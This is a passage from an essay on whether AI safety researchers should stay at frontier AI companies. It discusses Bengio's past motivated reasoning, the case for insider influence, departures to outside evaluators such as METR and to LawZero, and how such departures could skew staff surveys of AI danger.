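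Bengio also described how he had once dismissed the danger. He "couldn't face the fact" that his life's work could do harm, and he used motivated reasoning so that he could keep doing what he loved. This is unusually direct testimony that a leading researcher rejected the danger claim because of what he had at stake. But he had also told himself that any catastrophe was remote, and he changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT that AI was much further along than he had thought. Evidence of AI's power made him take its danger more seriously, which is the opposite of selective persuasion.

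Bengio concedes that safety-minded staff have "real reasons to continue" at the companies, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Insiders can object to a dangerous decision before it becomes public, and they can pressure their employers together, as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may hire someone less careful or nobody at all. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined that rushing to build powerful AI had an 80% chance of going well at Anthropic and a 60% chance elsewhere. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, provided that its presence doesn't make everyone rush more.

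These reasons are strongest for people whose job is to find problems and who have enough influence to get them fixed. They are much weaker for an engineer on a pretraining team, who would slow the company down slightly by leaving. They also depend on staff keeping their independence after years of working with colleagues they like and holding shares that may be worth a fortune.

Researchers who leave a company can keep access to its models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he is moving to METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. He thinks competition makes every leading company, including Anthropic, invest too little in safety. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would weaken one of the main reasons for staying. Another alternative is LawZero, the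 nonprofit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. So when Bengio warns about AI, he is also recruiting, which he says openly.

If many people follow Bengio's advice, the companies will lose the employees who fear AI most. In a survey, the remaining staff would then rate the danger lower on average than the whole staff had before. It would look as if working on AI had persuaded them of its power but not its danger, even if nobody had changed their mind.
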